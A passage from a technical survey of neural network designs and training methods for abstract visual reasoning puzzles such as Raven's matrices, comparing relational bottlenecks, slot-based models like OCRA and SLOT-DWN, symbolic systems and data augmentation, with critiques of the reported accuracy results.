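The function g receives only two panels at a time, but many rules involve three. To check whether the third panel contains the sum of the first two, f has to infer the answer from the total of g's outputs over all pairs. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) attributes part of WReN's error to making only one pass of pairwise comparisons. It introduces MLRN, which stacks several passes so that later ones can compare the results of earlier ones. Hahne and colleagues instead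 added self-attention, which lets each panel's vector draw on all the others. With auxiliary labels, their network ARNe beat WReN by 11.3 points on PGM.

DCNet, whose learning curves appear above, builds in more of the puzzle's layout by comparing whole rows. Putting each answer into the gap gives eight possible third rows, r₃ to r₁₀, alongside the complete rows r₁ and r₂. An encoder turns each row into a vector u(r), and DCNet subtracts the average of the two complete rows:

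d(rⱼ) = u(rⱼ) − ½(u(r₁) + u(r₂)).

If u captured only the rule that a row follows, d would be zero for the correct answer. DCNet then subtracts a learned transformation φ of the average over all eight answers:

h(rⱼ) = d(rⱼ) − φ( (d(r₃) + … + d(r₁₀)) / 8 ).

It does the same for the columns, adds the row and column results, and uses a small two-layer network to turn the total into a score.

The average of the complete rows is the same for all eight answers, so it would cancel out in the second subtraction if φ left its input unchanged. h would then be u(rⱼ) minus the mean of the eight candidate rows, and r₁ and r₂ would have no effect on it. How much the comparison with the first two rows affects h therefore depends on the φ that DCNet learns. This may help explain why Zhuo and Kankanhalli could remove that comparison and lose only 0.8 points on RAVEN, where the solution can be found from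 the answer panels alone.

### Learning where to look

WReN and DCNet need puzzles already divided into panels, but GAMR (Guided Attention Model for visual Reasoning) takes in a whole image and learns which parts to compare. In *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture*, Vaishnav (2023) based the design on the theory of active vision, which holds that people solve visual problems by shifting their attention in sequence.

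Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network whose encoder turns the image into a map of features. A controller, which keeps a state across steps, produces a query. An attention mechanism uses the query to pick out the relevant locations on the map and combines their features into one vector, which goes into a memory. After several such steps, a module similar to WReN's f and g processes the stored vectors in pairs, and the network combines the result with the controller's final state to give an answer.

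GAMR learns same-different problems from far fewer images than a standard network. *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023) lists results for networks trained on a small number of images from each of the 23 SVRT problems. With 500 training images per problem, GAMR averaged 76.8% accuracy on the 11 same-different problems and ResNet-50 averaged 55.0%. Doubling the images raised GAMR to 82.1% and ResNet-50 only to 56.9%. On the 12 problems about spatial relations, the gap at 500 images was smaller: 97.4% for GAMR and 85.2% for ResNet-50.

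Some of what GAMR learns carries over to other problems. Puebla and Bowers cite an experiment in which GAMR was trained only to judge whether two shapes match. Without further training, it scored 84.9% at judging whether four shapes form two matching pairs.

### Hiding the objects from the later layers

The functions that compare pairs in WReN and GAMR receive full descriptions of both objects. They can learn what "same" means, but they can also memorise which familiar objects go together. A relational bottleneck prevents this memorisation by passing on only the results of comparisons.

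ESBN (Emergent Symbol Binding Network), which Webb and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds comparison into the network with a two-column memory that stores vectors in one column and their keys in the other. An encoder turns each object, one at a time, into a vector z. ESBN compares z with every stored vector by a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It then retrieves a mixture of the keys whose vectors match best. A controller receives this mixture and writes a new key beside the new z. The controller never receives z, so it can learn that the third object matched the first, but not what either looked like.

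CoRelNet gets the same effect without keys or a memory. It stacks the vectors of all n objects into a matrix Z and computes

R = softmax(ZZᵀ),

as *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) sets out. Entry (i, j) of ZZᵀ is the dot product of objects i and j, and the softmax rescales each row to add up to 1. A small network then produces the answer from R alone.

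Suppose a puzzle shows objects A, B and A again, and that different objects have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The dot products are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the first and third rows of R are (0.42, 0.16, 0.42) and the second is (0.21, 0.58, 0.21). A puzzle with C, D and C gives the same R. If the later layers have learned the pattern from A and B, they can apply it to C and D even if neither object appeared in training.

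*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) found that CoRelNet generalised better than ESBN, which suggests that the similarity scores were enough without the keys. The comparison has to be symmetric. The networks generalised to new objects when both objects passed through the same transformation before the dot product, but not when each position had its own transformation. The paper says that a symmetric dot product always rates identical objects as more similar than different ones. This is guaranteed only if the vectors have the same magnitude, because a short vector can have a larger dot product with a longer one than with itself.

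*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) contrasts built-in comparison with the relation network inside WReN, which also compares every pair but has to learn how. The difference shows when there are few objects to train on. After training on five of the 100 characters in one of Webb and colleagues' tasks, ESBN scored 95.2%, a transformer 38.6% and a relation network 25.4%. The weakest networks score about 25% on this task.

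A simpler method closes part of that gap. Webb and colleagues also rescaled each puzzle's vectors so that every feature had the same mean and spread across the objects in that puzzle. This alone raised the transformer to 67.1% and another standard network, an LSTM, from 24.8% to 62.5%. Rescaling describes each object relative to the others, so it is a mild form of comparison.

Puebla and Bowers argue that ESBN doesn't learn an abstract idea of sameness. They trained it on pairs of shapes, one shape per picture. When both shapes were in the centre, ESBN learned the task within 20 rounds of training and then generalised perfectly to 13 new drawing styles, but it learned nothing when the shapes could appear anywhere in their pictures. Training left the encoder's weights practically unchanged, so the random starting weights were enough. In a test with random noise images, the networks assigned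 a probability of almost 1 to two identical images being the same, but changing a single pixel lowered this to almost 0.

ESBN treats two images as the same only if they are identical in every pixel. The dot product supplies this relation before training begins, which is a serious objection to the claim that ESBN learned sameness from a few examples. It does learn from a few examples how to use the relation, for instance to recognise the pattern A, B, A.

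### Finding the objects first

A bottleneck between objects is useful only if something has separated the objects. OCRA (Object-Centric Relational Abstraction), the network in Webb and colleagues' 2023 study, separates them with slot attention. A slot is a vector meant to represent one object.

The network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. It starts with six random vectors, called slots, and computes how well each matches each location on the grid. Each location is divided among the slots according to how well they match it. Each slot then moves towards the average of the grid's feature vectors, weighted by its share of each location. After three rounds, the slots usually represent different objects. Webb and colleagues trained this part of the network by having a decoder redraw the image from the slots, which requires no labels. They then froze this part before training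 on puzzles.

For each slot k, OCRA separates what the object looks like, zₖ, from where it is, mₖ. It describes each pair of objects by

rₖₗ = (zₖW · zₗW)v + mₖU + mₗU,

where W, U and v are learned weights. The dot product reduces the two appearances to one number, and v spreads that number over a vector. The last two terms record which positions the number belongs to. A transformer then looks for patterns among all the pairs.

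The position terms are essential because slots come out in random order. When Webb and colleagues attached the same pretrained slots to ESBN and CoRelNet, both networks performed close to chance on most tasks. They could detect that two objects matched but could not identify which two.

OCRA's transformer has to process every pair of objects, which becomes expensive. With 100 objects there are about 10,000 ordered pairs, and a transformer that relates every pair to every other makes about 100 million comparisons. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) avoids this by combining slots with Abstractors, a modified kind of transformer layer. In simplified form, the layer computes a new vector for object i as

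aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ,

where the weight wᵢⱼ depends on how objects i and j compare, and sⱼ is a symbol that contains nothing about object j's appearance. The number of comparisons now grows with the square of the number of objects, and Slot-Abstractors can handle puzzles with more than 100. Each layer also has several heads, which make separate comparisons in parallel, so one can compare shapes while another compares sizes.

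### SLOT-DWN: comparing bits with look-up tables

In November 2026, Say Eren and colleagues introduced SLOT-DWN, which also starts from slots but replaces the transformer with tables of zeros and ones.

1. **Find and order the objects.** A frozen slot encoder splits the image into slots. The network discards slots that attend to nothing and sorts the rest by position, from top to bottom and left to right. Each object is now a list of 64 numbers.
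2. **Convert the numbers to bits.** The network compares each number with five thresholds and writes a 1 for every threshold it exceeds. With thresholds of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, 0.3 becomes 11100 and 0.7 becomes 11110. Similar numbers differ in few bits. An object becomes 64 × 5 = 320 bits.
3. **Compare matching bits.** For each of the 320 positions, a small table takes the bit from one object and the same bit from the other, and returns a single bit. The network applies the same set of tables to every pair of objects.
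4. **Combine the comparisons.** A further layer of tables, each with four input bits, looks for patterns in the results. Training decides which bits go into which table as well as what the tables contain.
5. **Count the ones.** The score of an answer is the number of ones in the final output, multiplied by a constant. For same-different puzzles, the output has two halves, and the half with more ones gives the answer.

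A table for two bits has four entries. If it returns 0 for 00 and 11, and 1 for 01 and 10, its output is 1 only when the bits differ. With such tables in all 320 positions, two objects with the same code produce 320 zeros, even if the objects never appeared in training. Small differences between two copies of an object often disappear in step 2, because the numbers from both copies fall between the same thresholds.

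The wiring makes comparison easy to learn but doesn't force the network to learn it. Say Eren and colleagues describe the learned rules as independent of the objects' features by construction, which is slightly too strong. A table with four binary entries can be filled in 16 ways, and only four of these depend solely on whether the two bits match, including the two that always return the same value. The other 12 depend on the bits' individual values, for instance by copying the first object's bit.

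A look-up table's output jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no usable gradient for training. Training instead uses an estimate of how the output would change if different input bits were flipped.

### Training on five objects

Say Eren and colleagues tested SLOT-DWN on the four tasks that use Webb and colleagues' 100 characters. Besides same-different, these are:

- match-to-sample, where the solver sees a pair of objects and chooses which of two other pairs has the same relation;
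- distribution of three, where the second row must contain the same three objects as the first;
- identity rules, where the second row must repeat a pattern such as A, B, A with new objects.

The table shows accuracy on the other 95 objects after training on five. The slot-transformer uses the same pretrained slots as OCRA but passes them straight to a transformer, without a bottleneck.

| | Same-different | Match-to-sample | Distribution of three | Identity rules |
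|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles | 40 | 480 | 360 | 8,640 |
| Chance level | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 54.8% |
| GAMR | 83.5% | 72.2% | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| Slot-transformer | 68.5% | 74.0% | 60.6% | 78.3% |
| OCRA | 88.0% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| SLOT-DWN | 98.6% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 91.5% |

SLOT-DWN does much better than OCRA on same-different and slightly better on match-to-sample, while OCRA does slightly better on the other two tasks. Both beat the slot-transformer on all four tasks, by 11 to 30 points. With all 100 objects in training, the slot-transformer scores 98% to 100% on every task, about the same as OCRA, so the bottleneck matters only when there are few training objects.

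In these tests, training on fewer objects usually also meant training on fewer puzzles, but the identity rules task nearly isolates the effect of the number of objects. Going from 15 training objects to five reduces the training set only from 10,000 puzzles to 8,640, yet the slot-transformer's accuracy falls from 97.2% to 78.3%, while OCRA's falls from 96.7% to 92.8%. The shortage of objects must account for most of the decline.

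In a more extreme test, the networks trained on same-different puzzles made from only two objects. SLOT-DWN scored 85.3% and OCRA 66.5%, though OCRA's results varied considerably over the three runs. On the distribution-of-three task with four training objects, SLOT-DWN scored 72.1% and OCRA 65.6%. The gap was larger when the training set left out reordered versions of the same objects.

Say Eren and colleagues also tested whether SLOT-DWN relies on shortcuts. They trained it on distribution-of-three puzzles with a randomly chosen answer marked as correct, and its accuracy dropped to 23.8%. They take this as evidence that it normally relies on the rule. But nothing in a puzzle can predict a random label, so a network that relied on a shortcut would also have dropped to chance.

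### Training on a hundred puzzles

For a test with few puzzles, Say Eren and colleagues devised an odd-one-out task about orientation. In the easy version, each of three panels contains one object, and one object is rotated. In the hard version, each panel contains two objects, and only one in the odd panel is rotated. Random guessing is right a third of the time.

| Network | Easy, 100 puzzles | Easy, 1,000 | Hard, 100 puzzles | Hard, 1,000 |
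|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 79.2% | 97.6% | 82.3% | 89.0% |
| OCRA | 56.5% | 90.7% | 43.5% | 93.7% |
| Slot-Abstractor | 34.8% | 92.5% | 34.0% | 93.6% |
| SLOT-DWN | 92.6% | 97.9% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

With 1,000 training puzzles, the four networks score within about eight points of each other. With 100, OCRA does poorly and the Slot-Abstractor is at chance, although both have pretrained slots and a bottleneck. GAMR has neither and does best on the hard version. Its lead over SLOT-DWN is uncertain because each score averages three runs and GAMR's has a standard error of 3 points.

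The training procedure may have exaggerated the differences. In the experiments by Say Eren and colleagues, training stopped when a network had gone ten rounds without improving. With 100 puzzles in batches of 16, ten rounds are only about 70 adjustments to the weights. OCRA learns slowly, needing about 200 rounds on same-different to reach its final accuracy, compared with 50 for SLOT-DWN. Training may have ended before OCRA and the Slot-Abstractor had properly started to learn, in which case allowing more rounds without improvement would have helped, as would more data.

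The easy version doesn't require comparison either. The two ordinary objects are always upright, so a network could learn what four upright shapes look like and judge each panel separately. The results are good evidence that SLOT-DWN and GAMR can learn from 100 puzzles, but weaker evidence that built-in comparison is the reason.

### Which parts matter, and where the design falls short

Removing parts of SLOT-DWN gives a more direct test of its comparison stage. The figures are again for networks trained on five objects.

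| Version of SLOT-DWN | Distribution of three | Match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.4% | 88.5% |
| Encoder that does not separate objects | 60.8% | 57.4% |
| Slots left unsorted | 56.3% | 61.8% |
| Each object compared only with itself | 61.9% | 70.9% |
| Training chooses which bits to compare | 67.1% | 65.9% |
| Random choice of which bits to compare | 63.5% | 60.1% |
| No comparison layer | 75.1% | 73.3% |

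The designers built in the most useful piece of knowledge, which is to compare matching bits. Removing the comparison layer lowers scores by 9 and 15 points. Keeping the layer but letting training choose its wiring lowers them by 17 and 23 points, so five objects are evidently too few for the network to learn this comparison.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In it, Say Eren and colleagues checked how easily a simple classifier could tell from SLOT-DWN's internal bits whether a rule ran along rows, columns or diagonals. The classifier was right 67.5% of the time before the comparison layer and 80.7% after it. When they kept the wiring but filled the tables with random entries, the classifier was still right 75.9% of the time.

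The same wiring hurts performance when several rules apply at once. Say Eren and colleagues trained five networks on 5,000 matrices with one, two or three rules, and tested them on familiar and new shapes. DeepIQ, an older design, has a separate small network for each attribute.

| Network | One rule, familiar shapes | One rule, new shapes | Three rules, familiar shapes | Three rules, new shapes |
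|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-Abstractor | 99.5% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 78.3% |
| OCRA | 98.3% | 87.5% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| SLOT-DWN | 94.4% | 83.8% | 80.3% | 70.4% |
| GAMR | 83.7% | 79.0% | 74.8% | 66.1% |
| DeepIQ | 73.3% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 73.2% |

The two transformer-based designs score highest throughout. The Slot-Abstractor, which was at chance with 100 orientation puzzles, is the best of the five with 5,000 matrices. With three rules and new shapes, even DeepIQ does better than SLOT-DWN. Say Eren and colleagues suspect that comparing only matching bits makes it hard to combine rules about different attributes. Giving SLOT-DWN several tables for each bit position, and more heads in the next layer, raised its accuracy on familiar three-rule puzzles from 73.5% to 80.3%, but adding still more lowered it.

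### Supplying the rules as symbols

Some systems go further and build in the rules themselves. NVSA, by Hersche and colleagues, for example, starts with all of RAVEN's shapes, sizes and shades and 22 positions, which make 6,600 possible objects. Each shape, size, shade and position has a fixed random vector of 512 entries, each either +1 or −1. Multiplying an object's four vectors entry by entry gives the object's vector, and adding the vectors of all the objects in a panel gives the panel's vector. The neural network only has to learn to turn a picture into the right vector.

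The reasoning half then uses a method called probabilistic abduction, which works backwards from the panels to the rules that could have produced them. For every attribute, the system has a probability for each possible value in each panel. Suppose a rule says that size stays constant along a row. The probability that a row obeys it is

P = Σᵥ p₁(v) p₂(v) p₃(v),

where p₁(v) is the probability that the first panel has size v, and so on. If each panel is large with probability 0.9 and small with probability 0.1, then P = 0.729 + 0.001 = 0.73. The system makes a similar calculation for every rule on its list, applies the likeliest ones to the last row, and picks the answer panel closest to the prediction. NVSA's vectors allow it to do this about a hundred times faster than a direct search.

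NVSA thus never has to discover a rule. Zhang (2022) makes a similar point about his earlier system, PrAE, which introduced this kind of reasoning for RAVEN. In *Few-shot Concept Induction through Lenses of Intelligence Quotient Tests*, he argues that supplying explicit knowledge turns induction (finding an unknown rule) into abduction (choosing among known ones).

Zhang's later system, ALANS, is given less in advance, since nobody has to list the rules. It represents attribute values as matrices and treats the unknown rule as another matrix, which it finds for each puzzle by solving an optimisation problem and then applies to the last row. ALANS still assumes that rules take this algebraic form and, as Say Eren and colleagues note, keeps a fixed way of dividing a scene into objects and attributes.

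In *Symbolic Synthesis of Neural Networks*, Whitehouse (2023) tried to have a program search for useful symbols instead of supplying them. The task was to judge whether colour stays constant along the rows of a completed RAVEN-style matrix. The training set had only 128 matrices, and the validation set had 1,200. An evolutionary search generated short symbolic programs, each of which added a fixed set of features to a neural network's internal representation. After training these networks, Whitehouse discarded the half with the lowest training accuracy and searched for new programs similar to the remaining ones.

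The added symbolic features made both very good and very bad results more common. Among both the ordinary networks and those with symbolic features, the ones that generalised best had a training accuracy between 80% and 90%. Fewer than 20% of the 50 ordinary networks fell in this range, compared with at least 30% of the symbolic ones. Networks below 80% generalised worst. These included only one or two ordinary networks, but at least 20% of the symbolic ones by the third round of the search. Whitehouse suggests keeping networks with middling training accuracy in future. The experiment shows that symbolic features can change what a network learns from 128 puzzles, but not that they reliably improve it.

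### How much data does structure replace?

The few-object results come from much more data than the 40 training puzzles. Webb and colleagues pretrained OCRA's slot encoder on 180,000 unlabelled images of other characters, or 4,500 for each training puzzle, and SLOT-DWN uses the same encoder. For the matrices with several rules, Say Eren and colleagues trained a new encoder on 150,000 images, or 30 for each training puzzle.

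Without the pretraining, OCRA's advantage disappears. The table compares versions of OCRA trained on five objects.

| Version of OCRA | Match-to-sample | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| No pretraining | 58.7% | 53.5% |
| Slots passed straight to the transformer | 74.8% | 81.2% |
| Learned comparison of both full vectors | 63.6% | 76.6% |
| Learned linear comparison instead of a dot product | 50.7% | 48.1% |

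Pretraining contributes 27 and 39 points, and OCRA's way of comparing objects contributes 11 and 12. The last row shows that reducing each pair of objects to a single number is not enough. A linear layer only computes a weighted sum of the two vectors' entries, which can't measure how well the vectors match, whereas a dot product measures this from the start.

Webb and colleagues reasonably defend pretraining by arguing that people don't learn to see from scratch for each new task either. The slot-transformer had the same pretraining as OCRA, so the difference between their results can be attributed to the bottleneck. Pretraining still requires data, though, so the built-in structure replaces only labelled puzzles. GAMR is the main exception, because it learned the hard orientation task from 100 puzzles without pretrained slots.

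The bottleneck also helps less when training includes many different shapes. With 500 images for each same-different problem in SVRT, OCRA scored 79.9% and the slot-transformer 76.5%, a difference within the margin of error. On the spatial problems, OCRA scored lower than the slot-transformer, 89.3% to 94.1%.

Built-in comparison also does not guarantee that a network will recognise the same relation in unfamiliar drawings. Puebla and Bowers trained several networks on 28,000 same-different images of irregular outlines and tested them on 13 other styles, such as filled shapes, arrows and rectangles. GAMR, OCRA and ResNet-50 all scored about 99% on new images in the original style. On the other styles, GAMR averaged 79.8%, OCRA 73.9% and ResNet-50 68.9%. On a match-to-sample task with 196,000 training images, GAMR scored 69.2%, while OCRA (62.5%) did no better than ResNet-50 (62.6%). Even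 when GAMR was trained on nine styles at once, its accuracy dropped markedly on four others.

Puebla and Bowers conclude that these networks generalise by the objects' surface features more than by their relations. Their result seems to contradict Webb and colleagues', but Puebla and Bowers pretrained OCRA only on images from SVRT, while Webb and colleagues used a wide range of characters. A dot product can detect a match only if the encoder gives matching objects similar vectors, and an encoder pretrained only on outlines may not do this for filled shapes. If so, generalisation depends as much on the variety of the pretraining images as on the bottleneck.

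A network's structure can also fit one dataset too closely. MLRN, which stacks several rounds of pairwise comparison, scores 98.0% on PGM but 12.5% on RAVEN, the same as random guessing. As with its low score on I-RAVEN, too few training puzzles may partly explain this, but DCNet scores well above chance on PGM when trained on even fewer puzzles than RAVEN has. Małkiński and Mańdziuk observe that pairwise comparison modules have worked on many kinds of puzzle, whereas hierarchies designed around the rows and columns of a matrix suit only that format. MLRN's results show that pairwise comparison can also fail to transfer, even between two sets of 3×3 matrices.

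## Getting more training signal from the same puzzles

Researchers can try to get more out of each training puzzle instead of redesigning the network. The correct answer supplies at most three bits of information, but a matrix also has two complete rows that follow the rules, and the program that generated it records those rules. Several training methods use this extra information. The simplest is augmentation, which turns one solved puzzle into many by changing details that don't affect the rule.

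### When an altered puzzle is still correct

A change is useful only if one still knows the correct answer afterwards. Let f(x) be the correct answer to a puzzle x, and let T be a change to the puzzle and its answer panels. The change is valid when

f(T(x)) = T(f(x)),

which means that the altered version of the old answer correctly solves the altered puzzle. Take this matrix:

| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
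|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | one circle | two squares | three triangles |
| Row 2 | four triangles | five squares | six circles |
| Row 3 | two triangles | three circles | ? |

The number of objects rises by one along each row, and every row has one panel of circles, one of squares and one of triangles. The answer is four squares.

| Change | Number rule | Shape rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
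| Swap the first two rows | kept | kept | four squares |
| Replace every square with a star | kept | kept | four stars |
| Add one more object to every panel | kept | kept | five squares |
| Turn every panel by 90° | kept | kept | four squares, turned |
| Reverse the order of the second row only | broken | kept | squares, number unclear |
| Replace squares with stars in the second row only | kept | broken | four of an unclear shape |

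Whether a change is valid depends on the rule. The first row would also fit a rule that the first two numbers add up to the third, since 1 + 2 = 3. Adding an object to every panel would break that rule, because 2 + 3 is not 4. Replacing one shape with another is valid when the rule depends only on which shapes are the same or different, but Barrett and colleagues also allow progressions over shape types in PGM, and these depend on a fixed order of shapes. PGM's rules can also run down the columns, in which case swapping two rows would break a progression. Turning rows into columns is valid in PGM but not in RAVEN, where rules run only along rows.

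Rotation needs similar care. In the matrices that Say Eren and colleagues used to test several rules at once, an object's angle is an attribute. Rotating each panel by a different amount breaks a rule about angle. Rotating them all by the same amount keeps the differences between angles, but it may produce angles that never occur in the test puzzles and would break a rule that required an object to be upright.

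A change can also keep the answer but break the rule. If the first two columns of the example are swapped, the first two rows become 2, 1, 3 and 5, 4, 6, and the last row starts with 3, 2. Four squares is still the best answer, but the numbers no longer form a progression. A network trained on such copies would partly be learning a rule that the test never uses.

### Hiding one panel at a time

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Few-shot Visual Reasoning with Meta-analogical Contrastive Learning*, augmented training sets of as few as 14 RAVEN puzzles. They started from CoPINet and made copies of each puzzle with one context panel replaced by random noise. They trained the network to choose the correct answer for both the copies and the original. As in CoPINet, the scoring is contrastive: training raises the correct answer's score and lowers each wrong answer's score.

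The network must also find the same relation in a copy as in the original. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of enforcing this. The inference variant compares the rules the network predicts for the two puzzles, and the variational variant compares the network's internal descriptions of them. The generative variant has the network redraw the original panels, including the hidden one, from the copy.

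Hiding a panel can leave a puzzle with more than one possible answer. In the example above, a solver who can't see the two triangles in the last row can still work out that the answer has four objects, but not whether they are squares or triangles. Kim and colleagues describe the copies as only approximately equivalent to the original.

The table shows accuracy on RAVEN, with the number of puzzles per weight adjustment (the batch size) in brackets.

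| Training puzzles | CoPINet (32) | With altered copies (32) | Inference variant (32) | Generative variant (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| 35 | 11.1% | 13.7% | 14.1% | 19.0% |
| 77 | 13.5% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| 161 | 21.0% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 40.1% |
| 322 | 29.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% | 52.0% |
| 651 | 40.3% | 48.1% | 48.3% | 62.0% |

The accuracies in the top row are well below the 12.5% expected from guessing, probably because RAVEN's correct answer is the most typical of the eight panels. A network that has learned almost nothing scores the panels nearly arbitrarily, and it tends to give the highest score to one that is unusual in some way.

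### How much of the gain came from batch size

The generative variant seems to be far ahead, but it trained in batches of 2 and the others in batches of 32. Kim and colleagues chose the smaller batches because redrawing the panels takes more memory. In the same paper, they also trained models on puzzles with triangles, squares and hexagons and tested them on pentagons and circles, and the results suggest that batch size matters a great deal. Without any augmentation, CoPINet's accuracy rose from 25.0% with batches of 32 to 48.8% with batches of 2. The generative variant's accuracy rose from 43.8% to 73.8%, and with batches of 32 it did worse than simply adding altered copies (51.3%).

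All the scores in that test are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that it used only 80 puzzles. Differences of ten points between variants could therefore be due to chance, but a difference of 24 points is unlikely to be.

Small batches might help because they allow more adjustments. With 651 puzzles, one pass through the training set gives about 20 adjustments with batches of 32 and more than 300 with batches of 2. This may not be the whole explanation, since Kim and colleagues made 400 passes in the test with new shapes so that the training loss would settle. Small batches also make each adjustment noisier, which sometimes helps a network generalise.

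In the published version of the paper, Kim and colleagues reran the small training sets with batches of 2 for every method:

| Training puzzles | CoPINet | With altered copies | Generative variant | All three variants combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 24.3% | 28.1% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| 35 | 32.5% | 34.6% | 36.2% | 33.6% |
| 77 | 45.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% | 47.0% |
| 161 | 50.0% | 50.6% | 53.4% | 57.0% |
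| 322 | 54.3% | 58.1% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| 651 | 60.0% | 69.1% | 65.6% | 71.8% |

With 651 puzzles, the generative variant's lead over CoPINet shrinks from 21.6 points to 5.6, so most of the original lead came from batch size. The combined method still does better with 322 puzzles than CoPINet does with 651, so at that size it helps at least as much as doubling the data. Most of the gain at 651 comes from the altered copies, which add 9.1 points by themselves. Requiring the relations to match adds another 2.7, which is small enough that it might not appear in repeated runs.

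Kim and colleagues say that their method helps more when data are scarce. Its gain in percentage points is larger with less data, but it removes a smaller share of CoPINet's error. The inference variant removes about 5% of that error with 14 training puzzles, 18% with 651 and 27% with all 42,000, although the last comparison used batches of 32.

Batch size also complicates the comparison between CoPINet and DCNet in the learning curves above. DCNet's 60.1% with 658 puzzles is well above CoPINet's 44.5%, but DCNet trained in batches of 32, and CoPINet reaches 60.0% with about the same number of puzzles when it trains in batches of 2. A learning curve alone may therefore not show whether a higher score comes from a better design or a better training setting.

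### Was CoPINet learning the rules?

All these results are for the original RAVEN, where CoPINet can find the answer by majority vote among the answer panels. Training on the altered copies may reinforce this, because noise covers one context panel in every copy but never an answer panel, which makes the answer panels the more reliable source of information. The benefit of hiding panels might be smaller on I-RAVEN, or it might be larger because the network would have to learn the rules. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

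The published method does have one component that acts only on the context panels. It adds copies with the eight context panels in random order, which usually breaks the rules, and trains the network to tell these apart from the original. If D is the distance between the relations that the network finds in two puzzles, their similarity is K = exp(−λD), where λ is a constant. Training increases

log K(original, hidden-panel copy) + log(1 − K(original, shuffled copy)).

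With λ = 1, a network that puts the hidden-panel copy at distance 0.1 and the shuffled copy at distance 2 scores −0.1 − 0.15 = −0.25. A network that puts both at 0.1 scores −2.45, so a network can't do well by treating all puzzles as alike. On the full training set, the shuffled copies raised accuracy only from 93.5% to 93.7%. Some of them are also mislabelled, since shuffling does not break a rule about an attribute that has the same value in every panel.

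Kim and colleagues also trained the network to find the same relation in two puzzles with the same rules but different shapes. This requires knowing which puzzles share their rules, which the correct answers don't show. On shapes left out of training, CoPINet averaged 56.6% over RAVEN's seven layouts. Training on hidden-panel and shuffled copies raised this to 64.5%, and also matching different puzzles raised it to 72.7%. Matching different puzzles directly teaches the network that the choice of shape doesn't matter, which it would otherwise have to learn from many examples.

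### Taking the reordered puzzles away

Some datasets already contain the kind of variation that augmentation produces. For example, the standard training set for the distribution-of-three task includes the same objects in different orders, so a network can learn from the examples that order within a row doesn't matter.

Say Eren and colleagues removed the reordered context objects and trained two networks on puzzles made from only four objects. OCRA's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and SLOT-DWN's fell from 72.1% to 57.9%. Much of what OCRA appeared to learn from four objects therefore depended on seeing them rearranged.

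Leaving out the reordered versions also leaves fewer distinct puzzles. Three objects can appear in six orders, so fixing the order of the first row alone would remove five sixths of the possible puzzles. The experiment can't separate the effect of less varied orders from the effect of fewer puzzles, but it does show that results with few objects depend on how thoroughly the researchers rearranged those objects.

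SLOT-DWN may have held up better because it compares every pair of objects with the same tables. But its later layers are wired to particular positions, so it also has to learn something about order from the data.

### Comparing puzzles that share rules

Multi-label contrastive learning extends the idea of matching different puzzles. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe it as pretraining that gives similar internal representations to matrices with rules in common and different representations to unrelated ones. It is "multi-label" because a matrix can have several rules and share only some of them with another. A set of 651 puzzles contains 211,575 pairs to compare, but the comparisons overlap heavily and are much less useful than that many new puzzles.

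In the same work, Małkiński and Mańdziuk used augmentation that alters the images but leaves the panels in place. They flipped, rotated or shifted all the panels of a puzzle in the same way, or cut each panel into a 2×2 or 3×3 grid and rearranged the tiles the same way in each. This improved accuracy with every network and training method they tried.

These changes also require knowledge of the rules. Rearranging tiles preserves a pattern in which the third panel contains every object from the first two, but it breaks one in which objects move one place to the right from panel to panel.

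### Training without the answers

The first two rows of a matrix provide a training signal even without the correct answer. In their 2020 study of pretraining on photographs, Zhuo and Kankanhalli trained a network to give the puzzle's two complete rows a score of 1 and the eight candidate rows a score of 0. Their later network, DCNet, used the same ten rows.

One of those eight zeros is wrong, because the row with the correct answer also follows the rules. But the network scores each row separately, so it can't base a score on which rows came first. If it learns to recognise rows that follow a rule, the correct row should still score higher than the other seven. To solve a puzzle, the network chooses the candidate row with the highest score.

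This method reached 28.5% on RAVEN, with accuracy ranging from 20.7% for grids inside an outer object to 35.9% for single objects. When Zhuo and Kankanhalli set only the first row to 1, accuracy was 20.6%. Without training on the puzzles, it was 5.2%, which fits the explanation above for scores below chance. The network therefore learned more than a comparison with chance (12.5%) suggests.

The majority vote can't directly explain the result, since the network never compares one answer with another. So the network can learn something about the rules without being trained on the correct answers, but not much compared with the same type of network trained on them, which reached 77.2%. Some of that score may come from the vote, though.

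Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe a later method, the Pairwise Relations Discriminator, which learns to judge whether two rows belong together. The two complete rows of a puzzle are a matching pair. To make a non-matching pair, the method takes a row from another puzzle or replaces the last panel of a row. It solves a puzzle by finding the candidate row most similar to the first two. The method has a weakness similar to that of the shuffled copies, because rows from different puzzles can follow the same rule and still count as non-matching.

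### Labels that name the rules

Auxiliary labels give the network information that the puzzle itself leaves hidden. Barrett and colleagues introduced the twelve yes-or-no labels for PGM that ARNe later relied on, and encoded them as digits, with 1 for an object type, attribute or relation that plays a part in some rule. During training, the network predicts these digits as well as the answer, and the total loss is

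L = L(answer) + β·L(labels),

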